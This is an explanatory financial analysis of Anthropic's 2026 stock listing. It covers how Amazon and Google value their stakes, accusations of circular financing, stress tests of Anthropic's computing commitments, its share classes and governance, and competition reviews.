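Three months earlier, Anthropic's valuation seems to have been higher than Amazon's. Anthropic's charge for the notes grew by about $21.9 billion in the third quarter, which implies that it valued them at about $108.6 billion at the end of June. This assumes that the whole charge came from the notes, but the result is about $59.00 a share, almost exactly the Series H price. Amazon's figure at the time was $97.9 billion, or about $53.20 a share, and Amazon says it makes deductions for investments that are hard to sell.

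The companies probably made different allowances for the coming listing, since a fixed difference in method would not make Amazon's valuation lower than Anthropic's in June and higher in September. In its estimates, Amazon considers expected share offerings and how soon it might be able to sell. As the listing approached, Amazon had reason to reduce its deductions and expect a higher price, while Anthropic may have been more cautious. For example, if both had expected the shares to sell for $83, Amazon would have deducted about 4% for delay and uncertainty, and Anthropic about 15%.

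Anthropic's reported loss would have been $15.7 billion larger if it had used Amazon's higher valuation. The difference does not show that Anthropic chose a low valuation to reduce its loss, because its figure of $70.91 a share was just inside the $70 to $78 range it later gave for its offering. Amazon's figure of $79.44 was above that range. Amazon had little to gain from a high estimate, since changes in the notes' value are not counted in its profit.

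Both valuations were below the later market price. At $97 a share, the notes would have been worth about $178 billion. But investors in November knew things neither company could have known in September, so the later price does not show which estimate was better at the time.

### How much of this is cash for computing?

Amazon's $53.4 billion in other income brought in no cash, so none of it paid for chips or data centres. Amazon's cash flow statement for the second quarter starts with net income of $62.6 billion and subtracts the other income. After further adjustments, the statement shows $45.4 billion in cash from operations. Amazon spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment.

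Amazon's free cash flow fell as its paper gains grew. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its net spending on property and equipment. Amazon had an outflow of $42.4 billion in the year to September, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. It attributed the change mainly to higher investment, especially in AI. Amazon can cover such a shortfall from savings or by borrowing, and it raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026.

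Amazon could turn some of the gains into cash by selling Anthropic shares. The shares it held after the listing were worth about $161 billion at the offering price, nearly as much as the $173.0 billion it spent on property and equipment in the year to June. But a large sale could push the price down, and Amazon would normally owe tax on the profit.

Anthropic's loss on the notes used none of its cash, and Blake reports that the company still held more than $110 billion. The $65 billion from Series H increased its cash and shareholders' equity but did not count as revenue or profit. Whether Anthropic can pay for its computing capacity depends on its cash, what its operations earn and when its bills are due. Its net loss is a poor guide to this because a higher share price increases the loss but makes it easier for Anthropic to raise money by selling shares.

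## Is the money going round in a circle?

Amazon has invested $10 billion in Anthropic since April 2026, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Critics call such deals circular financing, because a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. But Amazon's money can cover only a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The bigger risk is that Amazon and the other suppliers are building data centres for very few customers.

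### How the circle would work

In Amazon's case, critics would describe these steps:

1. Amazon buys shares, which gives Anthropic cash.
2. Anthropic pays AWS for computing capacity, and Amazon records the payment as revenue.
3. With more capacity secured, Anthropic looks likely to grow, so other investors pay more for its shares.
4. Amazon reports a gain on the shares it already owns, as it did after Series H.

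Each step is legal and may be sensible. But Amazon's own cash helped to produce its higher revenue and its investment gain, which both look like evidence of demand for AI. Amazon can then use those results to justify building more data centres.

Suppose a supplier buys $100 of a customer's shares, and the customer spends the $100 on computing that costs the supplier $60 to provide. The supplier reports revenue of $100 and a profit of $40, but its cash has fallen by $60. In effect, it has swapped $60 of computing for some shares. That was a good deal if the shares are worth $100, but if they become worthless, the supplier has lost $60. In that case, its revenue was no sign that anyone else wanted the product.

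### What the Bank of England warned about

The most prominent recent warning came on 26 November 2026, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England's warning extends well beyond suppliers buying shares in their customers to bonds, private loans, leases and guarantees, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, and puts their total debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total measures what the companies might have to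 pay and includes no actual losses.

*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies behind the $4 trillion as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Four of the six supply Anthropic. Faisal also reports that the Bank raised concerns about Nvidia's support for other companies in the AI supply chain, which some have nicknamed the "Bank of Nvidia".

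The Bank's main concern is how losses would spread. One company can finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services, which makes it hard to tell who would lose money if the project failed. That could be a serious problem even if all of Anthropic's revenue came from satisfied customers.

"Opaque" is a fair description of Anthropic's own relationships. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 supply, investment or hosting relationships. Only four, with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX, were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. An investor reading one company's filings could easily miss money flowing back the other way.

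### How much of the spending could suppliers fund?

Amazon's $10 billion is about 9% of the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with AWS. If Anthropic draws everything Amazon has promised, the share rises to 23%. The other suppliers' promises are larger or smaller in proportion:

| Supplier | Paid so far | Maximum promised | Anthropic's promised spending | Maximum as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
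| Amazon | $10 billion | $25 billion | $110.0 billion | 23% |
| Google | About $30 billion | $40 billion | $121.3 billion | 33% |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | $5 billion | $44.9 billion | 11% |
| Broadcom | Probably nothing | $42 billion | $125.2 billion | 34% |

Broadcom's arrangement is the most circular of the four because Anthropic can use its notes only to pay Broadcom. Google has already paid a sum equal to about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum spending on Google's cloud, so the charge of circularity applies more to Google than to Amazon.

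In Amazon's case, Anthropic must get at least $85 billion from customers, other investors or lenders. Investors and lenders will keep providing money only if they expect customers to pay eventually, so whether the money is going round in a circle depends mostly on whether those customers exist.

A ten-year ratio also doesn't show how the money moves in the early years. If the AWS minimum is spread evenly, it comes to $11 billion a year, so Amazon's $10 billion would cover about the first 11 months. Amazon and Google together invested roughly $30 billion between April and the eve of the listing. Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 was about $19 billion, so its two largest cloud suppliers probably gave it more money in that period than it paid to all its computing suppliers.

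But Anthropic hardly needed their money to pay those bills. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the same nine months. Mowshowitz calculated before the listing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so since its founding it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned. Without the $30 billion from Amazon and Google, it would still have had about $100 billion.

Most of the suppliers' money had therefore not gone back to them by the autumn of 2026. It was in Anthropic's accounts and will help pay for capacity that arrives later.

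### Do Anthropic's finances answer the charge?

Anthropic's defenders can point to the revenue, computing costs, cash flow and cash holdings reported in its S-1 and the November amendment. All four figures are favorable, but they cover a period before most of the capacity and most of the bills arrived.

Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. Nolan (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

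According to Zinner, computing costs fell from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. Costs rose about fourfold in dollars, but revenue rose much faster.

Kahn reports costs that are hard to reconcile with the 55%. They include $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure used in research, which together equal 74% of revenue. The $9.7 billion may include other research costs, because Anthropic also said it earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. That would put computing infrastructure at less than half of revenue, which is much closer to 55%.

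The improvement then stopped. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, mainly because it rented expensive capacity at short notice.

Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, while Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same period. Both can be true because some costs, such as shares given to employees, use no cash. Subtracting Anthropic's small spending on property and equipment would not change the cash flow figure much.

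Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including money it could borrow through a credit line and would have to repay. The November share sales added $117.6 billion, for a total of about $264 billion.

Much of that money came from investors who don't sell anything to Anthropic. Amazon and Google invested about $41 billion of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised before its listing, and suppliers bought the $26 billion of shares sold alongside the listing. Suppliers therefore provided about 26% of all the money, or up to 32% if Microsoft and Nvidia had already invested everything they promised in 2025. The memory chip makers' undisclosed investments would raise that percentage somewhat. The public paid Anthropic $91.6 billion at the listing, more than all the known investments from suppliers combined.

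This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't depend on its suppliers' money to survive, but it does not show that Anthropic can pay for everything it has ordered. Payments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep them at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $213 billion a year, roughly three times the third quarter's pace.

### How much revenue comes from final customers?

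Most of Anthropic's revenue seems to come from outside the circle, but no public figure separates out what its suppliers spend on Claude themselves.

About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. In 2025, sales through Amazon's and Google's platforms were about $2.16 billion, or 47% of revenue, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article by 龙 based on a Reuters report. The cloud provider collects the customer's payment, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The money comes from a business that wanted to use Claude, so the sale isn't circular just because Amazon or Google handles the payment.

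The fees make Anthropic's revenue look larger than the amount it keeps, because Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as a cost. Reuters estimated the fees at $351 million in 2025, or about 16 cents of each dollar. OpenAI told its investors and employees that this accounting inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that accounting rules allow it because Anthropic itself sets the price and provides the service.

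The dispute matters less to the accusation of circular financing than it might seem. If the fee was still 16% in the first half of 2026, it came to about $1.3 billion. Without it, revenue would have been about $15.0 billion, and computing costs would have been about 60% of revenue instead of 55%.

The charge of circularity fits the cloud providers' own purchases better. Zinner notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. When Microsoft pays Anthropic for Claude and Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, money moves in both directions between the two companies. Even so, Microsoft may be passing on money from its own customers.

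These purchases could be large. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools that help programmers write code. GitHub is owned by Microsoft, one of Anthropic's suppliers. If the guess is right, about an eighth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from Microsoft and another eighth from Cursor, which sells Claude's work on to its own users.

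Anthropic's customer base has since become much broader. Rijo reports that by the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million. Purchases by Anthropic's suppliers can't easily account for so many large customers, although the total those suppliers spend with Anthropic would settle the question better.

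### Circularity and concentration are different problems

A supplier can depend heavily on one customer without investing in it. If that customer stops paying, the supplier loses the sales whether or not it owns shares in the customer.

AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts with suppliers of AI computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of that total. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion.

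Among the sellers:

- Oracle has about $300 billion of these contracts, all from OpenAI.
- Microsoft also has about $300 billion, of which $250 billion comes from OpenAI and $44.9 billion from Anthropic.
- Amazon has $248 billion from the two companies, of which Anthropic's minimum is 44%.

These figures cover only AI computing. The cloud providers also have long contracts with ordinary businesses, so Anthropic and OpenAI account for a smaller share of their total contracted revenue. Much less than the full $1.57 trillion may be firmly committed, because the total includes some contracts at their maximum value and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

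Share prices already appear to react to news about a single buyer. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. That day CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls. OpenAI also may not have lost any sales, because investors had adjusted its revenue upward to match how Anthropic counts marketplace revenue.

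Amazon risks more by relying on Anthropic as a customer than by investing in it. If Anthropic failed tomorrow, Amazon could lose the $10 billion it has invested since April and most of the $110 billion of sales it is building data centres to deliver.

### What if Anthropic's sales fall short?

Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than its customers have promised it, and most of those customers can leave at any time. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June. Its own commitments were $900.9 billion by November, more than 80 times as much.

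This rough stress test covers October 2026 to December 2030. In the first case, revenue stays at the third quarter's pace. In the second, it immediately falls by 25% and stays at that level, which is about the effect of losing two customers that each provide 12% of sales.

| | Sales stay flat | Sales fall by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $288 billion | $216 billion |
| Payments under existing commitments | $452 billion | $452 billion |
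| Other costs at the third quarter's pace | $95 billion | $95 billion |
| Shortfall | $259 billion | $331 billion |
| Cash and credit after the listing | $264 billion | $264 billion |
| Left at the end of 2030 | $5 billion | $67 billion too little |

If sales stopped growing, Anthropic could pay its bills until the end of 2030 but would use up nearly all its money. If sales fell by a quarter, the money would run out in the spring of 2030.

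These cases are deliberately simple. Some of the other costs use no cash, and marketplace fees would fall along with sales. Late deliveries would postpone some payments. Anthropic could end its agreements with SpaceXAI from early 2027, which could save tens of billions of dollars if its total includes those agreements in full. But it might have to cut prices to keep its customers, and sales could fall by more than a quarter.

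The suppliers' promises would help in the second case, though to very different degrees:

1. Amazon's $15 billion depends on deliveries and not on sales, so it could reduce the gap to about $52 billion. But the facility closes in May 2029, nearly a year before the cash would run out, so Anthropic would have to draw the money early.
2. Google's last $10 billion or so depends partly on revenue targets, and Zinner reports that Google can defer that part. The targets use revenue over the previous 12 months, which was only about $35 billion in September 2026. Even after a fall of a quarter, that yearly figure would keep rising for a while, so Anthropic might still meet an early target. It would be more likely to miss later ones.
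3. Broadcom's notes could cover up to $42 billion of chip rent, which would leave a gap of about $10 billion. Anthropic would still owe that money later.

Anthropic would need to raise the rest from investors or lenders, or persuade suppliers to accept less, while its sales were falling and it had little cash left.

### Who would lose?

The minimum payments give the cloud providers a legal claim, but Anthropic could pay them only if it had the money. A severe shortfall would therefore spread losses well beyond its shareholders:

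| Who | What they could lose | What would limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | Most of the value of their shares | They cannot lose more than they paid |
| Amazon | Its shares and notes, unpaid AWS bills and up to $15 billion of new investment | A lender's claim for $6.2 billion, and other customers for the capacity |
| Google | Its shares and unpaid cloud bills | It may be able to withhold its last $10 billion or so, and it has other uses for its chips |
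| Broadcom | Unpaid notes, and payments under its guarantee of the chips' value | Cash that Anthropic has set aside for it |
| SpaceX | About $37 billion a year of rent | It can use the machines for its own AI models |

Amazon's largest paper loss would be on its Anthropic shares, which were worth about $161 billion at the offering price. Amazon paid only $18 billion for its entire investment in the company, so most of that loss would cancel earlier gains. The data centres are different because Amazon has to spend real money to build them.

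If Anthropic alone were in trouble, Amazon could probably rent much of the capacity to someone else. AWS was already short of capacity, and a rival that had taken Anthropic's customers would need more machines. If demand for AI fell generally, OpenAI would probably need less capacity too, and Amazon would have trouble with its two largest AI customers at once.

Smaller suppliers would be in more danger because they have fewer other customers and often borrow to build. Faisal reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds, due in 2031, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. Investors demand that much only when they see a real chance of not being repaid. If Anthropic or OpenAI cut its orders, companies like CoreWeave could be among the first to miss debt payments, and their lenders would bear part of the loss.

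## What power do the cloud providers gain over Anthropic?

After the November 2026 listing, Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares do not let them vote for its directors. Their power comes from Anthropic's need for their data centres and from the customers it reaches through their marketplaces.

### Shares without votes

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of Anthropic stock:

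| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
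| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on charter changes that would harm that class. Amazon and Google own most of the Class N shares whose holders are publicly known, so together they could probably block such a change. This power protects the value of their shares but gives them no say over Anthropic's models, prices or managers.

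Class N shares generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon cannot gain votes while it keeps its shares.

Voting shares would not have given Amazon and Google much influence either. If every Class N share had the same voting rights as a Class A share, the two companies would have about 14% of the votes, and the founders could still outvote everyone else.

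The lack of a vote would matter more if the founders' Class F share disappeared. That happens if the company holding it has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then decide general votes alone, and a 28% voting stake would have a lot of influence. Class A shareholders would also decide the outcome if the founders deadlocked, because the Class F votes would then be split in the same proportions as theirs.

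### Who controls Anthropic?

The founders' majority elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public purpose, elects the other four (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The existing trustees choose new trustees, so a cloud provider cannot appoint one.

Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other three include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. A fifth seat is vacant.

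Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust's majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo. Any struggle for control would therefore be among founders, employees and trustees, and Amazon and Google would have almost no formal part in it.

### The 12% cap

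Amazon can convert its notes into Anthropic shares only while its stake stays at or below 12%, Lichtenberg explains. Rijo reported this limit as a cap on the stake itself, but Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing.

The two percentages probably use different share counts. If Amazon converted notes right up to the limit, its 1.94 billion shares were 12% of a total of about 16.2 billion. That total is more than the 13.2 billion shares outstanding but less than the 18.1 billion that includes every share Anthropic may have to issue.

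The cap does not protect Anthropic from a larger Amazon stake, because Amazon could have waived it for the listing, though it chose not to. Converting all its notes would give Amazon another $128 billion of stock at the offering price and bring its stake to 23.6%. The new shares would normally carry no votes, since Technopolis News describes the notes as converting into nonvoting stock.

Amazon had little reason to convert its notes quickly, because it gains from a rising share price whether or not it converts them. A smaller shareholding may also attract less attention from regulators.

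Google also has a limit, which Fortune put at 15%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains how such a limit worked at the listing. If Google's $10 billion purchase had taken it over an ownership threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note.

### What rights do the contracts add?

Anthropic's exhibits include the five financing agreements, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Investors' rights agreements often entitle large shareholders to financial information and help them sell their shares. The known terms that give suppliers leverage are mostly conditions on their money, such as Google's revenue targets, Amazon's delivery milestones and Broadcom's default terms.

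Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

Amazon does not appear to have broad exclusive rights. In the Series H announcement, Anthropic called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner", but it also described new capacity from Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, and said customers could get Claude on all three big clouds. The capacity deals also suggest that Amazon cannot veto Anthropic's suppliers, though it could have narrower rights over particular products or types of work.

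The cloud providers get commercial information just by selling Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that its marketplace arrangements give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". This information would be useful to a competitor, and all three providers also sell other AI models.

### Power over supply

Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It says the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". For example, the cloud providers might give computing capacity first to their own projects or to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". This concern is realistic because Amazon has invested in OpenAI.

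A provider has less freedom to withhold capacity that Anthropic has already ordered, because it would then lose payments and perhaps the contract.

The providers have more power over capacity that Anthropic has not yet ordered. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than it has signed for, and AWS has little to spare, so a provider could ask for a higher price, a larger minimum payment or cheap shares. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter show how much it will pay when it runs short. Amazon may already have used this power to get the discount on its April shares.

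### Power over sales

Marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes reported. Their share was 44% for the first nine months, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales still grew, to about $6.8 billion for the quarter, but Anthropic's other sales grew faster.

The providers may be taking a much larger cut than before. At the 2025 rate of about 16 cents per dollar of marketplace sales, fees in the first half of 2026 would have been about $1.3 billion. But Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in that period. If the increase came only from marketplaces, the providers kept at least 35 cents of each dollar. The Bloomberg figure may include other payments to the same companies, so the providers may not have raised their rates.

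Amazon and Google also collect much of the money that customers pay Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two companies were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier, according to 龙. A dispute with either company could delay those payments even where Anthropic has its own contract with the customer.

Before the S-1 became public, PitchBook (2026), a data company that covers private markets, warned that Anthropic's revenue and ownership would suffer if Amazon or Google reduced its support. The danger to revenue remains, but the danger to funding has shrunk since the listing because Anthropic now has ample cash and can sell shares to the public.

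Anthropic presents the marketplaces as an advantage because they let it reach the cloud providers' existing customers, and it believes no single company could easily match that reach. That view is reasonable, but so is the view that the marketplaces give the providers power over Anthropic, because a sales channel that brings in 40% of revenue is both valuable and hard to replace.

### What holds the providers back?

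Claude's availability on three clouds limits each provider's power over Anthropic. If Amazon raised its fees or promoted Claude less, some customers could buy through Google or Microsoft, or directly from Anthropic. Moving Anthropic's computing work to another provider is harder, because spare machines are scarce and Anthropic would still owe the first provider its minimum payment.

The providers would also hurt themselves by weakening Anthropic. A 10% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offering price would take about $16 billion off the value of Amazon's stake and $15 billion off Google's. Amazon would also risk the revenue it expects from data centres it is building largely for Anthropic.

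But a cloud provider that owns shares in Anthropic can still harm it as a competitor. Suppose a customer brings $100 of profit to whichever company's AI model it uses. If the customer chooses Google's Gemini, Google gets the whole $100. If the customer chooses Claude, Google has a claim on $13.40 through its 13.4% stake, plus whatever it earns from marketplace fees and computing. Google would usually still prefer to sell Gemini.

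Google probably has more power over Anthropic than Amazon does. Gemini competes with Claude for many business customers, and Anthropic expects to spend more than a third of its planned computing budget on capacity that uses Google's chips. Amazon has its own Nova models, but it has built much of its AI chip business around Anthropic as a customer.

The providers' power over Anthropic could change with the market for computing. While capacity is scarce, Anthropic needs the providers more than they need any one customer. If they build too much capacity, Anthropic could bargain harder over new orders, but the minimum payments would still tie it to prices and suppliers it chose in 2025 and 2026.

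### What competition authorities decided

Competition authorities examined these partnerships when they were much smaller. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply did not reach the 25% the law required.

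In November 2024 the CMA reached the same result for Google, but for a more substantial reason. It did not believe Google had gained material influence over Anthropic, meaning the ability to affect Anthropic's commercial policy.

The reason for the Amazon decision is unlikely to hold today. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, and UK customers would need to provide well under 1% of that for its UK revenue to exceed £70 million. The CMA would still need to find that Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic. Nonvoting shares make that harder to show, but the CMA might look instead at Anthropic's dependence on Amazon for computing and sales.

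Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report in January 2025 on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing, make it costly for AI developers to change providers, and give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

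Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that the cloud providers can see its prices and might favour others when they allocate capacity, which supports some of these concerns. Anthropic's minimum payments have also made it more expensive for the company to leave the providers. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the providers' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

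Google could have lost its stake through a different case. In November 2024, after a court found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the US Department of Justice proposed making Google sell its AI investments. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the department dropped that demand and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. Judge Amit Mehta's decision on remedies in September 2025 did not require Google to sell its Anthropic shares.

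The reviews left both companies free to invest more. Since April 2026 they have put about $40 billion more into Anthropic, including Google's purchase at the listing.

### Do computing bills make it harder to withhold a model?

Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing capacity whether or not it releases a new model. Kahn quotes Anthropic's statement in the S-1 that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the company's warning in the same filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". With these commitments, Anthropic could need the revenue from a model that it considers too dangerous to sell.

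There is no public evidence that computing bills have changed a release decision, but the financial pressure can be estimated. Suppose Anthropic withheld a new model and its sales stayed at the third quarter's pace for six months. With other costs also unchanged, this is how much it would need from its savings:

| | Before October 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over six months | $34 billion | $34 billion |
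| Payments under existing commitments | $35 billion | $59 billion |
| Other costs | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Needed from savings | About $13 billion | About $36 billion |

Anthropic could easily afford the first delay, since the $13 billion is about 5% of the cash and credit it had after the listing. A delay in 2028 would use nearly three times as much, unless sales had grown by then.

The true cost of a delay could be higher, because customers might leave for a competitor with a better model. But Anthropic could use the capacity reserved for the new model to run its existing models or do research. If it was short of capacity at the time, this capacity might replace some expensive short-term rentals.

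Slower sales could also postpone part of Google's remaining $10 billion, though not Amazon's money. The postponed amount would be too small to force a release while Anthropic has so much cash.

Anthropic says its legal form lets it put safety ahead of profit when necessary. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The founders and the trust can also resist shareholders who want a faster release, but they cannot use their votes to cancel a contract with a supplier.

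Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

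For now, competition seems to put more pressure on Anthropic than computing bills do. An industry-wide slowdown would reduce the risk of losing customers to a rival's newer model, but it would not cancel the minimum payments.
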